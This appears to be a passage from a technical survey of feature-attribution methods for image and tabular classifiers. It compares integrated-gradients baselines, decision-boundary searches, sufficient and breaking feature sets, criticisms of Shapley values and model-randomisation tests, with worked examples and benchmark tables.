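The new baseline accounts for almost all of the improvement in finding the defects and most of the improvement in deletion. For insertion, the path adds more than the baseline (0.056 versus 0.013). These results come from one network and one unusual kind of image, and the search is guided by similarity to a reference image instead of stopping at the decision boundary.

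The advantage of such searches also varies between tests. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, AGI and the method of Zhuo and Ge had insertion scores of 0.255 and 0.268 on ImageNet with ResNet-18, about the same as IG's 0.256. On flower photographs with the same network design, they scored 0.157 and 0.171, well below IG's 0.274.

A direct test for MFABA or AGI would run each search once, save its route, and compare these versions:

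1. Add up gradients along the search route, as the method does now.
2. Use the straight line between the same two ends.
3. Keep the straight line, but make the baseline by adding to the image the change that the search made to a different image.
4. Replace that change with random noise of the same length.
5. Average straight lines from independent Gaussian baselines.

Every version should explain the same output, preferably the margin, and use the same number of gradients. Comparing versions 1 and 2 measures the effect of the path. Comparing version 2 with versions 3 and 4 shows whether the baseline must come from a search on that particular image. Swapping whole baselines, as Kavak and Wachinger did, would be less informative here because a boundary search ends at almost a copy of the original photograph, so each image would get another photograph as its baseline.

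### Choosing a baseline from the boundary

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a baseline belongs on the decision boundary by definition, because it should be neutral and a two-class network is neutral where it gives each class a probability of one half. They add that the baseline should lie among the training data and be the boundary point closest to the input. A distant baseline may lie on a different piece of the boundary, and the line from it to the input may cross the boundary again, mixing gradients from several pieces. The line from the closest point can't cross the boundary again, because any such crossing would be closer to the input.

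Their algorithm, Informed Baseline Search, samples the boundary using training examples:

1. Start at an input and compute its class probability.
2. Pick a random training example of the class that the network does not currently predict.
3. Move part of the way towards it, with a step proportional to the difference between the probability and 0.5.
4. Repeat until the probability is close enough to 0.5, and save the point.

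Users run the search many times and choose the saved point closest to the input they want to explain. The steps can also shrink over time to prevent endless loops. Morasso and colleagues offer a proof that the search halts, but it shows only that the search can't stop anywhere except on the boundary. If the steps shrink too quickly, the search may never reach the boundary.

They tested the algorithm on four artificial two-class data sets: two with two features, one with three, and one of simulated brain images with 5,290 pixels, 53 of which carried information about the class. On the two-feature data sets, the sampled points matched the exact boundary from SplineCAM. On the other two, the points fell between the classes on a two-dimensional map made by another program. IG gave only positive attributions with the closest baseline, but both positive and negative ones with other baselines. They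 regard this as evidence that the closest baseline is best.

As with BIG, positive attributions are weak evidence of accuracy, because the geometry usually produces them. But using the closest boundary point as the baseline does not guarantee them. For the margin x₁ + x₂ + ReLU(6x₁ − 4x₂ − 1), the closest boundary point to (1, 1) is (0, 0). Halfway along the line between them, the ReLU switches on and the gradient changes from (1, 1) to (7, −3), so the attributions are 4 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

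All-positive attributions also don't show whether raising or lowering a feature supports the class. Morasso and colleagues want to know, for example, whether a larger hippocampus counts towards "healthy" or "Alzheimer's disease". They therefore recommend reporting the average gradient and the distance from the baseline separately instead of only their product.

For photographs, there may be no point on the decision boundary that is both close to the input and among the training data. The closest boundary points are usually adversarial examples, which contain unnatural changes, while points found by moving between training images are blends that may be far from the input. Neutrality is also less clear with many classes. At a point where beagle and foxhound tie, the model is neutral between those two but still scores both far above teapot.

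*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) looks instead for a baseline that is uninformative to the model, meaning an input that leaves it as uncertain as possible. Researchers usually choose black or random images because these seem uninformative to people. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) describes the reverse approach, which moves the boundary to the baseline, in this case an empty molecule. In every batch of 99 training examples, 33 were empty molecules labelled 1 and 33 were empty molecules labelled 0, so the network learned to give an empty molecule a score of 0.5. This works well when someone can train the model with explanations in mind, but it can't be used to explain a model that is already trained.

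Baselines drawn from noise or data also have weaknesses. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) argues that random noise is as unlike the training data as a black image is, and suggests that there may be no single baseline that suits every input and stays close to the data. Training images are realistic, but they differ from the photograph in many ways unrelated to the class.

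The experiments still favour noise baselines for image classifiers. Kavak and Wachinger compared Gaussian baselines with Expected Gradients, which draws its baselines from the data. A single Gaussian baseline scored better on deletion (0.127 against 0.174, where lower is better) and Expected Gradients scored better on insertion (0.372 against 0.347), but averaging 16 Gaussian baselines beat Expected Gradients on all nine measures. Nobody has made the same comparison with baselines sampled from the boundary. Boundary baselines may still be the better choice when there are two classes and a few meaningful features, and a user wants to know what separates one case from the opposite decision.

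### Keeping the original decision

*Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* raises a different objection, that boundary searches soon leave the region where the model's behaviour is meaningful. The altered images lost their original label after about two attack steps. The paper argues that once the features that identify a cat are gone, gradients are little evidence of how much the remaining features contributed to "cat". It therefore requires every intermediate point to keep the original decision, and calls points that don't "out-of-distribution".

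Its remedy, Local Attribution, explores only a small box around the image. Feature i may move by at most εᵢ = xᵢ/s, which is 5% of its value at the usual s = 20. Each step starts again from the original image, moves every feature by εᵢ/2 according to the sign of the latest gradient, and adds each feature's movement times its gradient to that feature's credit. The method first raises the loss for the original class, then repeats the process for other classes. It runs 21 searches of 20 steps each, or about 420 steps per image.

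By these formulas, the search on the original class adds |gᵢ|xᵢ/40 to a pixel's credit at each step, where gᵢ is the pixel's gradient. This is the size of gradient times input, averaged over slightly altered images. A pixel with value zero can't change and gets no credit, so Local Attribution also has a form of baseline blindness. Boxes proportional to pixel values did clearly better than boxes of constant width, which suggests multiplying by the input contributes to the scores.

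The table gives insertion scores on 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Method | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.109 | 0.058 | 0.045 | 0.324 |
| BIG | 0.205 | 0.122 | 0.083 | 0.369 |
| MFABA | 0.323 | 0.146 | 0.114 | 0.281 |
| AGI | 0.404 | 0.415 | 0.329 | 0.521 |
| AttEXplore | 0.443 | 0.324 | 0.299 | 0.407 |
| Local Attribution | 0.544 | 0.520 | 0.421 | 0.671 |

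Local Attribution also had better deletion scores than the four boundary-based methods on every network, though SmoothGrad's were better still. The size of Local Attribution's lead depends on the scoring program. Earlier programs ranked the pixels of each colour channel separately, while the new test ranked the pixels of all channels together. Under the old scoring, the lead over AttEXplore on Inception-v3 shrinks from 0.101 to 0.028, and AttEXplore is slightly ahead on VGG16.

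Taken literally, the rule that every point must keep the original decision allows a path to approach a boundary but not to cross it. On the straight line from an image to its nearest boundary point, every point before the end keeps the original label, and a single end point adds nothing to an integral. An ideal version of BIG would therefore satisfy the rule and still explain the whole margin. MFABA violates the rule only on its last step, while AGI's path may pass through several other classes.

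The rule also wrongly treats a changed decision as a sign that an input is unnatural. A real photograph of a foxhound is a natural input that a beagle classifier should label differently, while a badly distorted photograph of a beagle may keep its label. The success of Gaussian baselines also counts against the rule, since a line from random noise to a photograph normally starts outside the photograph's class.

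Local Attribution is meant to use only points that keep the model's original decision, but some of its points may cross the boundary. Changing every pixel by 2.5% produces a perturbation whose norm is 2.5% of the image's norm, more than ten times the average that DeepFool needed to change GoogLeNet's labels. Signed steps are less efficient than DeepFool's, so many points may still keep the original label, but the algorithm never checks the label. Recording it at every step, and comparing heatmaps with and without the points that cross, would show whether keeping the original decision improves the attributions.

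## Do attributions and boundary crossings pick out the same features?

Feature-set consistency, where an attribution and a boundary crossing select the same features, may be enough for someone who only wants to know which parts of an image mattered. A program can test for it by changing only the highly credited features and checking whether the decision flips, or by changing only the other features and checking whether the decision stays the same.

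### Sufficient sets and breaking sets

Suppose a classifier receives three yes-or-no features, which record whether an image shows a beak, wings and a tail. It predicts "bird" if there is a beak and at least one of the other two. Take an image with all three.

- A set of features is **sufficient** if holding it fixed guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. The minimal sufficient sets, from which nothing can be dropped, are {beak, wings} and {beak, tail}.
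- A set of features is a **breaking set** if changing only those features can flip the decision. The minimal breaking sets are {beak} and {wings, tail}.

The beak is also necessary, so every sufficient set contains it. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, gives the beak all the credit, although removing both the wings and the tail also flips the decision. If absent features are set to "no", the Shapley values are 2/3 for the beak and 1/6 each for the wings and tail.

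The sufficient sets and the breaking sets determine each other. Every sufficient set shares a feature with every breaking set. Otherwise, changing the breaking set could flip the decision while the sufficient set stayed fixed, which contradicts the definition of sufficient. Conversely, a set that shares a feature with every breaking set is sufficient, because holding it fixed leaves no breaking set entirely free to change. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the minimal sets of each kind are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every minimal set of the other kind. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives a simpler case in which changing either of two features alone breaks the decision, so the only minimal sufficient set contains both.

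This result concerns one input. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva had proved a version for the whole input space in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019). In their version, an explanation is a minimal rule, such as "beak and wings", that guarantees the prediction for any input that satisfies it. A counterexample is a minimal rule, such as "no wings and no tail", that excludes the prediction. Every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature, in this case the wings. To get an adversarial example for a particular image, a program takes the closest counterexample and copies the remaining features from the image.

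Two limits affect comparisons with boundary searches. First, the 2020 duality covers a change to any other class, so it does not apply when someone asks why a model classified an image as a beagle rather than a foxhound. Second, a typical PGD search changes nearly every pixel. The changed pixels form a breaking set that is far from minimal, so many of them may be unnecessary for the crossing.

Finding the minimal sets for a neural network requires a verification program, which can prove whether changing a given set of features can flip the decision. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) uses the duality to reduce this work. Every sufficient set must contain any feature that can flip the decision alone, and at least one feature from each pair that can flip it together.

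### Adding a distance limit

For photographs, the yes-or-no definitions are too strict, because large enough changes to a small group of pixels may flip almost any decision. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that the duality still holds when the changed input must stay within distance ε of the original.

The choice of ε then affects which features count. In the earlier two-feature model, with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the input (4, 2) is a distance of 3 from the boundary if both features can change, 3.75 if only x₂ can, and 5 if only x₁ can.

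| Limit ε | Minimal breaking sets | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁} and {x₂} |
| 4 | {x₂} | {x₂} |
| 6 | {x₁} and {x₂} | {x₁, x₂} |

Holding either feature fixed is enough at a limit of 3.5, but both have to stay fixed at a limit of 6. The test singles out one feature only at limits between 3.75 and 5.

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, avoid choosing a limit by measuring the distance itself. For a set S of features, they define

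ε*(S) = the smallest ‖δ‖ such that x + δ has a different label and δ is zero outside S

A good set of important features should have a small ε*, because slight changes to those features flip the decision. The remaining features should have a large ε*. These two criteria are graded versions of necessity and sufficiency, and neither requires replacing missing pixels with black, grey or blur.

In a linear model with two classes, ε*(S) is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector restricted to S. The best set of any given size therefore contains the features with the largest absolute weights, so ranking features by the size of the gradient is optimal on both measures. Integrated gradients (IG) with a zero baseline can do worse. For the input (4, 2), it gives the first feature more credit than the second (12 against 8), although a smaller change to the second feature can flip the decision.

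### Scores for nine rankings

Hsieh and colleagues estimated ε* with PGD, using 100 steps and repeatedly halving the distance limit, so the estimates are upper bounds. They selected the top 5%, 10%, and so on up to 45% of the features in each ranking, and computed the area under the curve of ε* against the number of features selected. The table gives averages over 100 images for a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and a ResNet trained on ImageNet.

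| Ranking | Digits: changing the other features (higher is better) | Digits: changing the selected features (lower is better) | ImageNet: changing the other features | ImageNet: changing the selected features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 88.0 | 91.7 | 27.1 | 45.5 |
| IG | 86.0 | 92.0 | 26.0 | 46.3 |
| Expected Gradients | 93.2 | 91.1 | 26.9 | 48.8 |
| SHAP | 75.5 | 101.5 | 18.3 | 60.0 |
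| Leaving out one feature at a time | 74.1 | 104.4 | 22.3 | 58.5 |
| Learned mask (Fong and Vedaldi) | 78.6 | 176.6 | 21.6 | 158.0 |
| Counterfactual | 69.9 | 102.8 | 27.1 | 46.1 |
| Random | 64.4 | 193.8 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| Greedy-AS | 98.0 | 82.8 | 31.6 | 44.0 |

The plain gradient does well, as expected from the linear case. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that it benefits from not assuming a reference value. On ImageNet, three methods (SHAP, leaving out single features, and the learned mask) selected pixels that were harder to use for crossing the boundary than random ones. The learned mask scored poorly partly because Fong and Vedaldi designed it to avoid the fine patterns that attacks exploit.

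The random ranking is surprisingly hard to beat. If the boundary is flat, a random quarter of the pixels accounts for about a quarter of the normal's squared length, so the shortest crossing that changes only those pixels is only about twice as long as the shortest crossing overall. This helps explain why even the best ImageNet ranking reduced the area by only 22% compared with random.

The counterfactual ranking comes from a search for a nearby input with a different label, with a limit on how many features may change. On digits, changing the pixels it selects crosses the boundary much more easily than changing random ones, but holding them fixed protects the decision only slightly better than holding random ones fixed. The search finds one set of changes that flips the label, but other sets can flip it too. In the bird example, a search that returns {wings, tail} likewise gives no information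 about the beak.

Greedy-AS, Hsieh and colleagues' own method, chooses features to optimise these measures:

1. Sample 5,000 random subsets of the features not yet selected.
2. Add each subset to the selected features, and estimate ε* for the result.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts ε* from which features each subset contains.
4. Select the 5% of features with the best coefficients, and repeat.

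The random subsets let the method detect features that matter only together, like the wings and tail. A simpler version that tested features individually scored 171.6 on digits when the selected features were changed, more than twice Greedy-AS's 82.8. But Greedy-AS took 136 seconds to select the top 20% of pixels in an ImageNet image, while the plain gradient took 0.02 seconds.

Greedy-AS leads in the table, as expected, because it optimises what the table measures. On ImageNet, its advantage over the plain gradient and the counterfactual method was not statistically significant when the selected features were changed. It had the best insertion scores on both image collections when random values filled the missing pixels, but SHAP had a better deletion score on ImageNet. When black filled the missing pixels on digits, IG had an insertion score of 803, compared with 502 for Greedy-AS.

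One strength of the approach is that it can credit absent features. Adding a horizontal stroke at the bottom of a 7 turns it into a 2, so the black pixels there help to make it a 7. IG with a black baseline gives those pixels no credit. When Hsieh and colleagues searched only for crossings into a chosen class, the highlighted area was at the lower right for "why not a 2?" and at the upper left for "why not a 9?".

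### Easy to attack or important to the decision?

Tests based on small adversarial changes may find features that are easy to attack instead of those behind the original decision. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) criticizes Hsieh and colleagues' measure and similar tests on related grounds, because the changed inputs may not resemble the model's training data. Hsieh and colleagues accept that Greedy-AS uses the regions most vulnerable to attack, but say that these regions are often meaningful, such as a dog's face.

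They also asked 30 people with a computer science background to mark the words most relevant to the category of short texts. Greedy-AS's top five words matched the marked words best, with an average precision of 0.76, compared with 0.73 for Expected Gradients, 0.67 for the counterfactual method and 0.61 for IG. This supports the claim that the words are meaningful to people, but it is weaker evidence about which words the model used, since the model classified only 71% of test texts correctly and may have relied on other words.

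An experiment by Rahnama and Tseng shows that crossing a decision boundary may require changing many pixels. When they attacked only the 2% of pixels that an earlier attack had changed most, the ImageNet network still classified 80% of the images correctly. Attacking only the other 98% reduced accuracy to 12%.

Direct comparisons of the selected features show partial agreement. Ignatiev and colleagues trained an ensemble of decision trees to distinguish real handwritten digits from generated ones. For each of 100 images, they pooled the pixels from the 100 smallest breaking sets they found, which gave about 60 pixels on average. They then compared these with the same number of top SHAP pixels. The overlap was 40%, while two random selections of that size would share about 8%. Many of the shared pixels lay at the edge of the image, where changing one pixel could flip the decision. The generator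 tended to leave grey pixels there, and the model had learned to detect them.

In 2021, Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with two counterfactual methods on tabular data. The feature rankings often differed, and the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the decision.

### The dispute over Shapley values and relevance

Some of this disagreement persists even with exact computation. A feature is logically relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. By the duality, it then also belongs to a minimal breaking set. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that exact Shapley values can be nonzero for irrelevant features and zero for relevant ones.

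Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with a model that has only four possible inputs.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), the output is 1. It stays at 1 as long as x₁ is 1 and changes if x₁ becomes 0, whatever x₂ is, so only x₁ is relevant. SHAP uses the average output, which is 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with only x₁ known, 1.25 with only x₂ known and 1 with both known. Revealing x₁ first raises the average by 0.25, and revealing it second lowers it by 0.25, so the Shapley value of x₁ is zero. Revealing x₂ first raises the average by 0.5, and revealing it second leaves it unchanged, so the Shapley value of x₂ is 0.25.

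*Explainability is Not a Game* describes a similar model that predicts a student's number of extracurricular activities. It predicts one activity for every honours student, and for other students the prediction depends on their household and field of study. For one honours student, the Shapley values are 0 for being an honours student, 0.08 for household and −0.5 for field of study. Létoffé and colleagues also construct a continuous model with the same pattern, in which an output counts as changed if it moves by more than a small tolerance.

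In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) anticipate the objection that the two measures capture different properties. They argue that a feature with no role in keeping or changing a prediction should have no importance. They also show that if an adversarial example changes an irrelevant feature, another one exists that keeps that feature at its original value and changes no additional features. Therefore, some minimal adversarial example changes a feature exactly when that feature is relevant.

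The reply is still partly right, because much of the conflict in the four-input model comes from the choice of output to explain. SHAP explains why the output is 1 instead of the average, 0.75, while relevance concerns whether the output is exactly 1. If SHAP instead explains a decision score that is 1 when the output equals 1 and 0 otherwise, its values are 1/2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which agrees with relevance.

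Changing the output does not always remove the conflict, since the earliest counterexamples were models with only two classes. But some of the credit given to irrelevant features is reasonable. For example, if a model predicts class A when either of two features is 1, and the input is (1, 0), the first feature guarantees the decision. The second feature is therefore irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is −1/8. Knowing only that the second feature is 0 makes class A less likely, so the negative value correctly reflects evidence against class A, even though the first feature overrides that evidence. It is harder to defend a value of zero for the only feature that controls the decision.

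Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing the value function so that v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. Irrelevant features then always get zero, and relevant ones always get a positive value. In the four-input model, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. In the bird example, the values are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Other researchers have taken up the criticism. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which measures how much each fact in a database contributes to a query's answer, proposes its measures as possible replacements for SHAP. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) lists several more proposals, including one based on indices of voting power.

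Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under their score with the top five under SHAP. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the first few ranks. The average overlap ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 for tabular data and was 0.00 for a convolutional network on handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings have essentially no correlation, which fits the result for digits but not the data sets where the overlap was 0.70 or 0.84.

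The result for digits is also less decisive than it looks, because two rankings of 784 pixels can highlight the same stroke and still share none of their top five pixels. For complex models, the new method also checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so a small set of pixels can pass only because few sampled images match it. Ignatiev and colleagues' comparison of about 60 pixels per image is a fairer test of whether the methods select the same region, though it used a different model and only two classes.

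### What an attribution can reveal about nearby inputs

A 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as IG and SHAP, and model classes rich enough to contain functions that can bend near the input. Under these conditions, someone who uses only the attribution to infer how the model behaves near the input may do no better than random guessing. Sarpong and Commey cite the theorem for a broader claim, that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

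Three models, each with a single feature x, show why. Each outputs 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, and predicts class A when its output is above 0.5.

| Output | IG from 0 | Effect of raising x slightly | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | output rises | 0.5 |
| min(2x, 1) | 1 | no change | 0.25 |
| min(2x, 3 − 2x) | 1 | output falls | 1.25 |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 1 in every case. By linearity, the same problem arises in additive models with many features, where each feature's attribution can fail to distinguish between these shapes. ReLU networks can represent all three.

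The conditions matter because the plain gradient, which is linear but not complete, correctly describes the effect of small changes. At x = 1, it is 1, 0 and −2 for the three models. It misses the larger effect of x in the second model because of saturation.

BIG, which starts IG from the nearest boundary point, is complete but not linear, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But its attributions have the same weakness here. The output is 0.5 at every boundary point, so BIG gives x a credit of 0.5 in all three models. The boundary points are more informative because they show that in the first two models the decision flips when x decreases, and in the third it flips when x increases. A method that finds the boundary but reports only the attribution discards this information.

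### Randomising the model

An explanation of a network should change if the network does. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing this by replacing trained weights with random ones and comparing the heatmaps. Hsieh and colleagues ran a version of the test that randomises only the last layer and measured the rank correlation between the explanations before and after. A low correlation means the explanation depends on the weights.

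| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.11 |
| Learned mask | 0.17 |
| Greedy-AS | 0.18 |
| Counterfactual | 0.26 |
| Plain gradient | 0.30 |
| IG | 0.30 |
| Leaving out one feature at a time | 0.49 |

In a randomisation test, attributions from the two methods that search for boundary crossings, Greedy-AS and the counterfactual method, changed more than those from the gradient and IG. AGI has also passed a randomisation test, but Pan and colleagues judged the result from example heatmaps.

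Boundary-based methods should pass this test easily. Randomising the last layer changes how the network combines its internal features into class scores, which moves every decision boundary, so a search will usually end at a different point. A low correlation is also weak evidence of quality, because a heatmap of fresh random noise would score about zero, better than any method in the table. Binder and colleagues raised this problem in 2023. They also pointed out that after the upper layers are randomised, strongly active units in the lower layers still tend to have a large effect on the output. Even a faithful explanation may therefore keep some of its original pattern.

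Methods that follow the boundary closely can also be unstable when the network stays the same. Hsieh and colleagues slightly changed images of digits and measured what share of each method's top 20% of pixels changed. The share was 61% for Greedy-AS and 57% for the counterfactual method, compared with 45% for the gradient and 20% for Expected Gradients. They suggest that Greedy-AS may faithfully reflect a boundary that is sensitive to small changes, and propose testing it on more robust networks or smoothing its explanations.
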